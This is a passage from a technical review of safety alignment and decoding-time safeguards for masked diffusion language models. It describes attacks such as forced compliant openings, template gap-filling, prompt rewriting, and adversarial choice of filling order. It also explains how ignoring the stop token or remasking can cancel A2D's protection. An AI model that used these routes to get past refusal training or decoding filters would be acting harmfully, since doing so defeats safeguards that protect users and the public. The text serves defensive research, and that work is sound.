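A consistent network would have the same perplexity in every row of the last column. The actual perplexities differ by at most 4 percent, but that is 0.059 bits per token, and these texts are 1,024 tokens long. The probability of the average text therefore differs by about 60 bits, a factor of around $10^{18}$, between left-to-right and probability-margin filling. So similar perplexities cannot establish similar harm rates, although harm rates need not differ by nearly as much, since a text can lose probability to others that are equally harmless.

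Inconsistency also changes which answers a model prefers. Turok and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest exact probability. On LSAT reading comprehension, it got 65.1 percent right when they scored the options from left to right and 60.2 percent with greedy confidence. Averaged over six tests, the figures were 58.5 and 56.8 percent. Both methods revealed one token at a time, so a consistent network would have given each option the same probability under both, up to rounding.

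Other studies support this but test the condition less directly. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) calculated the probability of the same text in different but equivalent orders. They found statistically significant discrepancies in 16 of 18 language models on news and in all 18 on Wikipedia text. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some reading forward, some backward and some in a scrambled order. With perfect learning, all of them would assign a text the same probability. The perplexities of the forward and backward models had a correlation above 0.99, though the forward models did slightly better, by a margin that grew with model size. The models trained in a scrambled order did much worse. Since each model learned only one order, the experiment shows how hard some orders are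 to learn but doesn't test whether one network assigns a text the same probability in different orders.

Some orders suit a task better than others. People add long numbers from right to left because each digit depends on the carry from the digit to its right. Zhang and colleagues had LLaDA add ten-digit numbers in four settings. Accuracy was 69 to 84 percent from left to right, 87 to 94 percent from right to left, and 89 to 99 percent when the model first filled the positions it was most confident about. These runs filled blanks in parallel, so the figures combine the effect of order with the error that parallel filling adds. In a separate test with left-to-right and right-to-left models, they found that order hardly mattered for a nearly perfect model and mattered more as errors grew.

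### The error from filling several blanks at once

In Turok and colleagues' table, the number of tokens per pass affects perplexity far more than the rule does. Going from one token to eight raises perplexity by a factor of six to eleven. Better training cannot remove all of this error, because the model draws the tokens in a pass independently even when they depend on each other. In *ParallelBench*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that expects "New York" or "Mexico City" and may write "New City".

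The standard measure of the loss is conditional total correlation. For $k$ blanks filled in one pass, it is

$$C=(H_1+\dots+H_k)-H_{\text{all}}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of blank $i$ given the text already in place, meaning its uncertainty in bits, and $H_{\text{all}}$ is the entropy of all $k$ blanks taken together. When $ac$ and $bd$ are equally likely, each position has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, so $C=1+1-1=1$ bit. Kang and colleagues prove that the output of even an ideal model diverges from the data by at least the expected total of $C$ over all passes. If each pass fills one blank, that total is zero.

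How fast the error grows depends on the task. Suppose the model has to put a ten-item list in random order, using each item once. It always succeeds if it fills one position per pass. By Kang and colleagues' formula, it succeeds 25 percent of the time with two positions per pass and 0.04 percent of the time if it fills all ten at once. When they trained LLaDA 1.5 on this task, its accuracy fell as predicted as it filled more positions per pass. Copying a list produces no such error at any speed because the prompt determines every item.

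Parts of a text can be independent even when the text is not fully determined. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) uses random walks, in which each point is a random step from the last. Once the midpoint is known, the two halves are independent, so a sampler can fill one point in each half at the same time without error.

Such cases are hard to recognize in ordinary text, and the network's confidence is an unreliable guide. If each of two positions is a fair coin flip, the network predicts the same probabilities for each position whether the flips are independent or always match, but $C$ is 0 bits if they are independent and 1 bit if they match. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, estimated $C$ on four masked diffusion models. On three of them, even the best prediction of $C$ from the separate positions was off by about one bit.

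High confidence can be misleading. In another of Kang and colleagues' tasks, the model must replace exactly one randomly chosen item in a list. With ten items, each position keeps its item with probability 0.9. A rule with a threshold of 0.85 therefore fills all ten positions in the first pass, and with greedy token choice it replaces nothing and always fails. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule fills one position at a time and always succeeds.

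The usual measure of sampling error can also hide safety failures. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial source of eight-bit blocks in which one bit almost always matched the parity of the other seven (whether they contained an odd or even number of ones). They gave the sampler the exact probabilities and let it fill each block in one pass. Nearly half the blocks broke the parity rule, because the sampler drew the parity bit independently of the others. Yet the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the mismatch over texts from the true source, stayed at 11 to 13 nats however strict the rule was. The reverse divergence, which averages over the texts the sampler produces, rose above 70. The reverse measure is the relevant one for safety, where the concern is texts that the sampler produces and the source would not. *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026), which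 studies how few passes an adaptive sampler needs, sets its error limit with the forward measure, and a sampler could stay within such a limit while still producing forbidden combinations.

Checking each block and rejecting bad ones can remove the error completely, but Zhang and colleagues prove that exact correction needs at least $2^C$ proposals on average, with $C$ in bits. That minimum is two in the two-token example, where half of all pairs are valid, and about a million when $C$ is 20 bits. Remasking may remove many visible errors, but they also prove that it is not guaranteed in general to correct the distribution.

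*Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (Campbell, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to account for dependencies between tokens with less computation. The network drafts all the blanks independently, then checks the draft one token at a time with extra layers that take the earlier drafted tokens into account. It keeps each token with a probability that depends on how well the two predictions agree, redraws the first one it rejects, and starts a new draft from there. This roughly halved the number of network runs needed for a given quality. However, the checks' target distribution depends on where earlier drafts were cut off, so the method avoids independent draws but does not make the network consistent.

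### Which safety claims carry over

A harm rate measured in one order holds exactly in every other order only if all three conditions hold. No trained network is likely to be fully consistent, so a harm rate or attack success rate measured from left to right is evidence about the rates in other orders but does not bound them. The strength of that evidence depends on how inconsistent the network is on harmful text, and the measurements above used ordinary text. There is reason to expect more inconsistency on harmful text. Refusal training changes the network's predictions in the situations it covers, typically when the answer is empty or has just begun, but it may barely change them when the end of a harmful answer is already in place. If so, the training itself makes the two orders disagree. Kim's swap test could check this hypothesis.

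Testing several rules helps less if they fill positions in similar orders. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) observes that filling the most confident position first often comes close to writing from left to right. An evaluator who tests both rules may have tested nearly the same order twice. Random orders, right-to-left orders and a search for the worst order would add more.

A result for one token per pass does not carry over to several tokens per pass, even if the measured probability of harm is exactly zero. In the "always mix" example, that probability rose from 0 to 0.25 with perfect predictions and tokens sampled faithfully from them. Evaluators therefore need to test at the speeds users will choose, and users of an open-weight model can choose any speed.

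If the sampler removes a token from every draw, no text will contain it, whatever the order, the number of blanks per pass, the temperature or the amount of remasking. Requirements on combinations of tokens are harder to guarantee. A sampler that fills one blank at a time can prevent "always mix" in any order by checking the words on both sides of each blank before it draws. If it fills both blanks in the same pass, the phrase can get through, because neither word is there yet when the other is checked.

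Evidence of harm under one rule also applies in part to others. Once an evaluator has found a harmful text under one rule, they can compute its exact probability under any other deterministic rule by replaying that rule on the text. This takes little compute and may show that a rare failure in one order is common in another, but it cannot uncover harmful texts that are likely only in orders nobody has sampled from.

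## Training a model to stay safe at every step and in every order

No evaluator can test every filling order, but a developer can try to train a model so that its safety depends less on the order. Ideally, the model would avoid harmful output from any partial text the sampler reached. Jeung and colleagues designed A2D for this purpose, and it sharply lowers attack success rates in the five orders they tested. Those are a small fraction of the possible orders, however, and the method relies on a sampler that respects the stop token.

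### What an invariant would demand of the weights

An inductive invariant, a condition that every possible step preserves, cannot strictly exclude harmful text under honest sampling, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. But we can replace the condition with a number. Give each partial text $s$ a value $V(s)$ of at least 0, and give every finished text that the judge classifies as harmful a value of at least 1. Then require, for every partial text and every action $a$ that the scheduler may take there,

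$$V(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. The expected value then never rises during a run, whatever the scheduler does. At the end it is at least the probability of harm, so that probability cannot exceed the value of the empty text. This is a standard tool of probability theory, though applying it to decoding is an inference and not a published result.

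Suppose the toy model's scheduler may use either honest sampling or greedy choice at each step. The lowest values that satisfy the condition are 0.01 after a refusal, 1 after compliance and 0.0298 for the empty text. To lower the value after compliance, training has to change what the model does once it has begun to comply. More generally, the model should move toward stopping from every partial text that contains harmful material, under every allowed next step.

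Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of at least 0.99 at every blank of any partial text that already contains harmful material, and the run ends when a stop token appears. If each token is sampled from the model's probabilities, the chance of adding ten more ordinary tokens is at most $0.01^{10}=10^{-20}$ in any filling order. Filling several blanks per pass does not weaken this bound, because the draws are independent and each has at most a 0.01 chance of producing an ordinary token. Always choosing the most likely token would end the run at once. But the guarantee applies only after harmful material is present, so it limits how much the model adds but does not prevent harmful material from appearing.

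### Recovery from any state

In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced a similar idea for networks, called self-stabilization. A self-stabilizing system reaches a correct state from any starting state and, if no further fault occurs, stays in correct states from then on. Recovery is an additional requirement because staying correct is an invariant, and an invariant places no condition on states outside it.

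*A Taxonomy of Daemons in Self-Stabilization* (Dubois and Tixeuil, 2011) describes two adversaries that a self-stabilizing system faces, the starting state and the schedule. In decoding, harmful words supplied by a user correspond to a bad starting state.

One example is a network in which neighboring computers should have different colors. A computer that shares its color with a neighbor switches to the first color that none of its neighbors has. This works if neighbors never act at the same moment. But if all the computers start out white and act together, they all turn black, then all white, and so on forever.

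In another example, computers in a ring pass tokens along at random, and two tokens merge when they meet. If all the computers act together, which prevented recovery in the first network, this network recovers and a single token eventually remains. A scheduler that alternates between two tokens, moving each one place at a time, can keep them apart forever. A model that recovers when it fills blanks one at a time may also fail when it fills several at once, or the reverse, so each kind of schedule needs its own evidence.

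Self-stabilization is a weaker guarantee than a safe model needs. Recovery is a liveness property, guaranteed only to happen eventually, so it may come after the harm is done. The guarantee also depends on faults eventually stopping. Supplying the opening words is a single fault, but a scheduler that keeps forcing tokens causes new faults until the text ends.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

Ordinary refusal training does little to teach a model to recover. The toy model shows how an evaluation can miss this. One way to make the toy model safer is to lower the probability of a compliant opening from 0.02 to 0.001. Another is to keep that probability at 0.02 and lower the probability of the harmful answer after such an opening from 0.90 to 0.10.

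| Training | Harm under honest sampling | Harm after a forced compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original toy model | 0.0278 | 0.90 |
| Safer opening | 0.0109 | 0.90 |
| Safer continuation | 0.0118 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who used only honest sampling would slightly prefer the safer opening, although it gives no protection once somebody supplies the first words.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training had mostly made the opening of answers safer. They measured how far models' predictions with and without this training diverged at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Making a version of Llama-2-7B without refusal training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" was enough to lower its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent.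 A developer can therefore get good safety test results by changing little more than the opening.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training results in this shortcut. People who write example answers do not naturally start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, a model that always refuses at once almost never starts a harmful answer, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

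Their remedy was to write such examples artificially. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Half the time $k$ was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 of these examples, and included ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. After fine-tuning, attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57.0 percent.

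The training also helped against an attack that varies only temperature, top-k and top-p. The attack's success rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on one benchmark and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent on another. The developer had not trained against particular sampler settings, so deeper training can evidently protect against schedules it did not include. But the training covered random depths up to 100 tokens, and a low average over those depths does not limit how bad the result can be at the worst one.

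Later work has extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It measured how strongly each method suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Averaged over three models, the score was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for training in stages. Models may also have the information they need to recover late in an answer, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a readable internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

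The choice of training states matters too. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that reasoning models trained only on safe reasoning generalize poorly because they inevitably enter unsafe states. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes collecting candidate states along an answer, picking the one that most strongly favors a harmful continuation, and training the model to refuse from there. This comes closer to making safety an invariant than training at random depths does, because it targets the worst state among the candidates, though not necessarily the worst overall.

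### A theorem about depth

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats a left-to-right model as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It defines a model as safe if the probability of reaching harm is at most $\varepsilon$ from every harmless state that can still lead to harm. This definition resembles the requirement above.

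Their main theorem is narrower: with enough training of a suitable strength, refusals become nearly absorbing, meaning that the chain almost never leaves them. But they model training as raising the probability of staying in a refusal, so the conclusion is close to the premise. They separately assume that a refusal is absorbing.

The formula can also produce probabilities above 1. In their worked example, the sum that should give the probability of staying in a refusal is about 1.5. They acknowledge that long training makes the values too large and rescale them in their numerical experiments. Even a corrected theorem would not help much against a forced compliant opening, because it describes what happens after a refusal, not how the model reaches one.

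Kao and colleagues' experiments are more useful as evidence about training data. They fine-tuned three small models, the largest with roughly two billion parameters, on refusal examples with phrases rotated into different orders. Gemma's average safety score was 0.61 after this training, compared with 0.46 after training on examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Kao and colleagues say that larger models and practical usefulness remain open questions.

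### Early in the text and early in the run

Training a masked diffusion model can be shallow in two ways, because a token can come early in the text or early in the run. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by placing a compliant phrase at different points in an otherwise blank 128-token answer. The phrase was always placed before the first pass, so only its position varied. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the refusal-trained versions of LLaDA and Dream.

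| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Start of the answer | 93.9 | 74.1 |
| One eighth of the way in | 71.9 | 31.6 |
| Halfway | 38.3 | 5.1 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7 | 5.1 |

The start of LLaDA's answer is the most sensitive place, but a phrase far into the answer still does a great deal of damage if it appears early in decoding.

Wang and colleagues also examined refusals that LLaDA predicted but did not output. When it gave an unsafe answer, refusal tokens appeared among its predictions during the run in 98 percent of cases, but the sampler selected one in only 4.1 percent. The schedule can therefore affect safety, because a model can favor a refusal at one blank and lose it when the sampler fills other positions first.

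Jeung and colleagues measured the depth of refusal training over the whole run. They took 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts with safe and unsafe responses, and had the untrained LLaDA write a harmful answer to each. They then started from blanks and restored each answer one token at a time. Let $S$ be the set of positions already restored, $y_S$ their tokens and $i$ the next position. At each step they computed

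$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_S)_i\;\big\|\;q_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_S)_i\big)$$

which is zero if the trained and untrained models make the same prediction for that position. They did this in left-to-right, confidence-based and random order. For both LLaDA and its successor LLaDA-1.5, the divergence was high in the first steps and quickly fell, in all three orders. Refusal training therefore barely changes the predictions once much of a harmful answer is in place, which is what one would expect if it makes a network's filling orders disagree.

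### How A2D trains a model

A2D modifies the usual training of masked diffusion models, in which a network learns to restore words that the developer has blanked out. For each prompt $x$ and response $y$, the developer draws a blanking rate $\lambda$ uniformly between almost 0 and 1, and turns each token into a blank with that probability. If $z$ is the resulting partial text, training minimizes

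$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{blank in}\ z}\log q(y_i^{*}\mid x,z)\Big]$$

The target $y_i^{*}$ at each blank is the original token if the response is safe and the stop token if it is harmful. For example, if three words are missing from a sentence about breaking into a car, the model learns to put a stop token in each blank.

Varying $\lambda$ is what makes the training cover the whole run. With a uniform rate, every number of blanks is almost equally likely, and so is every choice of positions for a given number. A response of $L$ tokens with a particular set of $m$ blanks therefore comes up with probability of about

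$$\frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{m}}$$

The probability of drawing any given set of blanks is never zero, so in principle the training covers every partial text that blanking can make from its harmful responses. But for a particular set of 50 blanks in a 100-token response, that probability is about $10^{-31}$, so the developer has to rely on the model to generalize from the sets it was trained on. The average loss could also be low even if the model fails badly on a few sets, and an adversarial scheduler would look for those. Picking the worst set for each response, as *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* picks the worst state, would come closer to an invariant.

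The safe responses, which Jeung and colleagues call the retain set, keep the model from stopping everywhere. They include answers to harmless prompts and safe answers to harmful prompts. Without the latter, the model could learn to react to the prompt alone. The whole training set has 30,000 examples according to the paper's main text, but 3,021 according to the appendix, of which 1,733 are harmful and 1,288 belong to the retain set.

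They chose the stop token because the models already use it to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space after it. Two ordinary words and a reserved symbol the model had never seen worked nearly as well against attacks. But with those targets, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged from 55.3 to 60.5 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for the stop token.

When Jeung and colleagues repeated the divergence measurement on LLaDA-1.5 after A2D, the divergence stayed high throughout the run in all three orders. This is good evidence of deeper training, but it does not by itself show that the model is safe, because divergence measures how much the predictions changed and not whether they became safer.

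Jeung and colleagues tested A2D against attacks using the first 160 prompts of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In a template attack, the user supplies harmful text with gaps for the model to fill. This attack succeeded against LLaDA in 82.9 percent of cases before A2D and 1.3 percent afterward, compared with 79.6 percent after conventional refusal training on the same kind of data. In a more extreme test, the model received a harmful answer with only one sentence missing, and A2D reduced the success rate to nearly zero on all three models. This test approximates the last steps of a run, where earlier training had the least effect.

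The idea also carries over partly to left-to-right models. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 to stop after a harmful beginning. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening words fell to zero, from 47.5 percent for Qwen-2.5 and 46.3 percent for Llama-3.1. But an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt still succeeded against Llama-3.1 in 29.4 percent of cases, down from 42.5 percent.

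### Five orders

Jeung and colleagues repeated the attacks with five unmasking rules: left-to-right, right-to-left, random order, confidence (their default), and entropy, which fills the blank whose prediction is least uncertain. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Order | Template attack, LLaDA | The same after A2D | Rewriting attack, LLaDA | The same after A2D | Rewriting attack, LLaDA-1.5 after A2D |
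|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 81.3 | 1.3 | 71.3 | 22.5 | 18.8 |
| Right to left | 79.4 | 0.6 | 76.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Confidence | 83.1 | 1.3 | 76.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Entropy | 84.4 | 0.6 | 75.0 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Random | 76.9 | 1.3 | 73.1 | 18.1 | 15.6 |

A2D works about equally well against the template attack in every order. A rate of 0.6 percent is one successful attack in 160 prompts, and 1.3 percent is two. For Dream the rate was zero in all five orders, though zero successes in 160 prompts are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9 percent at 95 percent confidence.

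Under the rewriting attack, LLaDA's rate rises from 12.5 percent in the default order to 22.5 percent from left to right, or from 20 prompts to 36. LLaDA-1.5's rate rises from 11.3 to 18.8 percent. A user who runs the sampler can choose the order, so a guarantee has to account for the highest rate.

The worst order is also hard to guess, and an evaluator cannot find it once and reuse it for other models or attacks. Before A2D, left to right was the safest of the five orders for LLaDA against this attack, and afterward it was the most dangerous. Against the A2D version of LLaDA-1.5, an attack that disguises the request as another task was most successful in the confidence order, where it succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent in the entropy order.

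Even the highest rate in a column may underestimate the attack's success rate, because a scheduler can choose a different order for each prompt. For LLaDA, that rate would be 22.5 percent if the 36 prompts that succeeded in the highest-rate order included every prompt that succeeded in the other four. If no prompt succeeded in more than one order, it would be 71.3 percent, the sum of the five rates. The actual rate is presumably between the two. The rewriting attack also adapts its prompts to the model's answers, so the prompts may have differed between orders, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

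A low attack success rate can also mean that the model cannot generate usable text in a given order. Before A2D training, the rewriting attack succeeded against Dream only 0.6 percent of the time when the model decoded from right to left. Jeung and colleagues explain that Dream mostly produced stop tokens in that order, probably because its developers built it from a left-to-right model.

The five orders tested are a tiny sample of those possible. Jeung and colleagues generated answers of 512 tokens, which a sampler can fill one at a time in more than $10^{1166}$ fixed orders, and rules that react to the text allow still more. None of the five rules searches for harmful output. The confidence and entropy rules use only the model's certainty, and the other three use neither the harmfulness of the text nor the model's tendency to stop. The results are valuable support for the claim that A2D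 works in several quite different orders, but the tests could not establish that it works in every order, so "any order" in its full name describes the aim of the training.

### The cost for harmless requests

A model that stops too readily is safe but less useful. A2D caused no wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. For a harder test, Jeung and colleagues used the 70 longest prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. With A2D, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7 to 47.1 percent, a difference of six prompts. Dream's fell from 14.3 to 12.9 percent, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7 to 54.3 percent.

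With so few prompts, neither the loss nor the gain is very certain. Conventional refusal training was clearly worse for LLaDA, with compliance of 25.7 percent. A2D also had little effect on general ability. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 percent on general knowledge and reasoning and from 41.4 to 40.6 percent on math and science questions. Its coding score rose from 32.6 to 35.0 percent.

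### What the sampler has to respect

A2D puts its refusal into the stop token, so the sampler has to obey that token. Jeung and colleagues offer an interpretation of their method that shows how much depends on this. In their view, the trained model behaves as if it contained a classifier that estimates the probability $h(s)$ that the partial text $s$ is harmful. If $P_0$ is the model's ordinary distribution over other tokens, its predictions are approximately

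$$P(\text{stop}\mid s)\approx h(s),\qquad P(v\mid s)\approx\big(1-h(s)\big)\,P_0(v\mid s)$$

for every token $v$ other than the stop token. If $h(s)$ is 0.99, each harmful token keeps only a hundredth of its usual probability. Forcing it then costs an extra 6.6 bits, and forcing ten of them an extra 66. But truncation that removes the stop token and rescales the rest divides by $1-h(s)$, which leaves exactly $P_0(v\mid s)$. To the extent that the interpretation is accurate, such a sampler would cancel the protection without forcing any particular harmful token.

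Jeung and colleagues believe that the protection is more widely spread. They took the attack that disguises requests as other tasks and added an instruction not to produce the stop token. The attack's success rate against LLaDA fell from 17.5 to 12.5 percent, although one might have expected it to rise. But this test changed only the prompt, and the sampler still obeyed any stop token the model produced, so the result does not show what happens when the sampler ignores the token.

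A2D also assumes that filled positions stay filled. Singh (2026) found in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that safety training in masked diffusion models, including A2D, can fail when the sampler remasks filled positions.

Neither assumption is a property of the weights, so how well A2D protects depends on who runs the sampler.

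## Filters and constraints applied during decoding

If safety depends on who runs the sampler, a host can add a filter to the sampler that checks every step in advance and blocks those that would lead to a violation. When a program can check the requirement exactly, such a filter can guarantee "no harm" under every filling order, temperature and choice of tokens, which training cannot do. The guarantee holds only if every step passes through the filter.

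### What a monitor can enforce

Security researchers call this kind of filtering runtime enforcement. A monitor runs alongside a program, inspects each step before it executes, and halts the program if the step would complete a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that sees only the run so far, and can only halt it, can enforce safety properties but no others.

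When the monitor halts a run, it has observed only a finite beginning, and it would halt every other run with the same beginning. Halting is therefore correct only if all those runs violate the requirement, in which case the beginning is called bad. "The model eventually refuses" has no bad beginnings, so the monitor can never correctly halt a run for violating it, however long the refusal takes. The monitor also can't enforce "equal distributions", because it observes only one run.

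Some safety properties also cannot be enforced in practice. The monitor has to detect a bad beginning with a computation that finishes in time, and nobody has one for "the text as a whole is not harmful".

Halting also leaves the text unfinished. A sampler can instead remove the disallowed tokens, rescale the probabilities of the rest and continue. AI companies already offer this method, called constrained decoding, as structured outputs.

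### Keeping an acceptable text within reach

The filter should allow a token only if the resulting partial text is completable, meaning that some way of filling in the rest gives an acceptable text. If the filter blocks only tokens that complete a violation, the sampler may reach a partial text that it cannot finish without a violation.

Suppose a text has four tokens, each of them `(`, `)` or `x`, and is acceptable if every bracket has a partner. Nine of the 81 possible texts are acceptable. When the sampler writes from left to right, the filter only has to compare the number of open brackets with the number of positions left. After `( x`, one bracket is open and two positions remain. Another `(` would leave two open brackets and only one position to close them, so the filter removes it, although it breaks no rule yet. After `( x x`, the only permitted token is `)`.

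When a partial text has blanks, the check has to determine whether they can be filled to give an acceptable text. Three acceptable texts fit the partial text `_ ( _ _`: `x ( ) x`, `x ( x )` and `( ( ) )`. The sampler may put `(` in the first position, which leaves only `( ( ) )`, or `x` in the last position, which leaves only `x ( ) x`. It may not do both, because `( ( _ x` has two open brackets and only one blank. As with "always mix", a sampler that fills several blanks in one pass has to check the new tokens together.

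Completability is an inductive invariant. The empty text is completable if any acceptable text exists, every permitted step keeps the text completable, and a finished text is completable only if it is acceptable. The sampler cannot get stuck, because a completable text with blanks left always has a permitted token. Remasking also keeps the text completable, since any acceptable completion from before the remasking is still a completion afterward. The guarantee therefore holds for every filling order, temperature, retry and choice among permitted tokens. It also holds under truncation if the sampler applies the filter before truncating.

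Early stopping is the exception, because `( x` is completable but not acceptable. If the scheduler may stop anywhere, the filter must require every partial text to be acceptable as it stands. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result about decoding.

### Checking the gaps against a grammar

Real formats need more than a count of brackets. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures, such as the syntax of C++ or of the data format JSON. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, published the first method that enforces such a grammar on diffusion models. Whenever the model proposes a token, the method takes three steps:

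1. It builds a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, that accepts every text containing the fragments written so far in the right order, with anything in the gaps.
2. It combines the automaton with the grammar into a new grammar, which generates only the texts that satisfy both.
3. It tests whether the new grammar generates any text at all. If not, the sampler rejects the token and draws another.

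The test first marks the symbols that produce text directly. It then keeps marking any symbol that has a rule using only marked symbols, and it succeeds as soon as it marks the grammar's start symbol. In the worst case, the number of rules in the combined grammar grows with the cube of the number of automaton states. The method avoids building most of this grammar by creating rules only when the search reaches them, which skipped 98 to 99.99 percent of the rules in Mündler and colleagues' experiments. The median delay was 0.1 seconds per response, and the longest was 7.8 seconds.

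If the model keeps proposing tokens that fail, the method writes a valid ending using the text that the search found. This happened often with weak models. DreamCoder, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, wrote valid C++ 11.0 percent of the time without the filter, 19.0 percent with it, and 99.2 percent once automatic endings were added, but only 5.2 percent of the final programs passed their tests. A filter guarantees only the requirement it checks, and a valid program can be useless or harmful. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that its filter could help people generate valid but malicious commands.

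Mündler and colleagues' check also treats each gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. In the bracket example, it would accept `( ( _ x` because `( ( ) ) x` is valid, even though the blank can hold only one token. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in C++. A `for` loop needs two semicolons between its brackets, but treating gaps this way lets the model close the brackets around a single blank.

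Zhang, Li and colleagues draw ten fillings of the blanks from the model's own predictions and accept the token if at least one filling can begin a valid program. This check may wrongly reject a token, but it never wrongly accepts one, because the filling proves that a valid program is possible. On partial C++ programs known to have a valid filling, ten draws found one about 98 percent of the time. With the model Dream, the share of valid C++ programs rose from 87.6 percent under Mündler and colleagues' method to 96.0 percent. The check still ignores the maximum length of the response, and only 91 to 93 percent of Java programs were valid, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute mainly to programs that reached the length limit before they were complete.

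The method in the finite-automata paper exactly enforces requirements that a finite automaton can check by itself, such as a list of banned phrases. It samples all the tokens of a pass jointly from the model's predictions, restricted to fillings that satisfy the requirement. It could therefore block "always mix" even when the sampler fills both words at once.

### When only a classifier can judge

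Completability is too weak a test for harmfulness in general. Almost any partial text has some harmless continuation, such as a sudden apology, so the filter would block hardly anything until the last moment. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the value $V_t$ of a partial response, defined as the probability that the judge will accept the finished response if the model continues by honest sampling. The filter removes every token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

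They prove two guarantees for exact values. From every text the filtered sampler can reach, the probability of a safe ending is at least $c$. The filter also seldom disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the probability of a safe response to a given prompt, then

$$\Pr(V_t<c\text{ at some step}\mid\text{the response is safe})\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof considers the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V_t)/V_t$. Among responses that end up safe, the average of these odds never rises from one step to the next, so they rarely rise far above their starting value. In the toy model, where $p$ is 0.9722, setting $c=0.5$ gives a bound of 2.9 percent on the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs. The actual share is 0.2 percent, consisting of responses that begin by complying and then refuse. On a prompt where the model is safe only half the time,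 the same threshold gives a bound of 1, which is trivially true.

If the values are exact, the safety guarantee is stronger than Einbinder and colleagues state. A finished response has value 0 or 1, so the filter removes any token that would complete a harmful response. If the value starts at $c$ or above, some permitted token always remains, because the value of a text is the average of the values one step later. No scheduler choosing among permitted tokens could then produce a harmful response.

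Nobody has exact values, however, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a small network that takes the model's internal states as input. Their proofs do not cover these estimates. They restore the second guarantee by adjusting the threshold on a separate set of safe responses, so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of safe responses to new prompts from the same source. This calibration does not limit how many harmful responses get through, and it does not cover an attacker's prompts, which come from a different source. If none of the tokens their implementation draws passes the filter, it uses the one with the highest estimated value.

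The table below gives percentages from one experiment on three sets of prompts. The last column shows the share of safe responses that the filter was allowed to disturb.

| Prompts | Safe without the filter | Safe with the filter | Allowed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 65 |

The filter made responses safer, but 6.5 to 7.5 percent of them were still harmful, even though the filter could disturb a large share of the safe ones.

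*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that holds with probability 1. A cost model gives each new token a safety cost of at least 0, and a response is safe if its total cost stays within a budget. The sampler tracks the remaining budget as part of its state, much as the "red key" filter kept a flag. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

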